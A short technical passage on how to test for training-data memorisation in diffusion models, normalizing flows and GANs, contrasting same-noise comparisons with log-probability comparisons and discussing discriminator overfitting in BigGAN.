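Comparing images made from the same noise works for diffusion because the data distribution determines the ideal path from noise to image. Two deep flows, or two GANs, can represent the same distribution but assign different codes to the same face, so different outputs from the same code would not be evidence of memorisation. For flows, a better test is to compare the log-probabilities that two networks trained on separate data assign to the same images, as Guth and colleagues did with their density models.

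GANs have no fixed loss, so they have no validation curve that could turn upward to show overfitting. BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training images while the generator's samples remained visibly different from them. This resembles the diffusion result but has a different cause, because the network that overfits in a diffusion model also generates the images, whereas a GAN's discriminator only guides the generator. The delay before a diffusion model starts copying therefore can't be used to predict when a GAN will.
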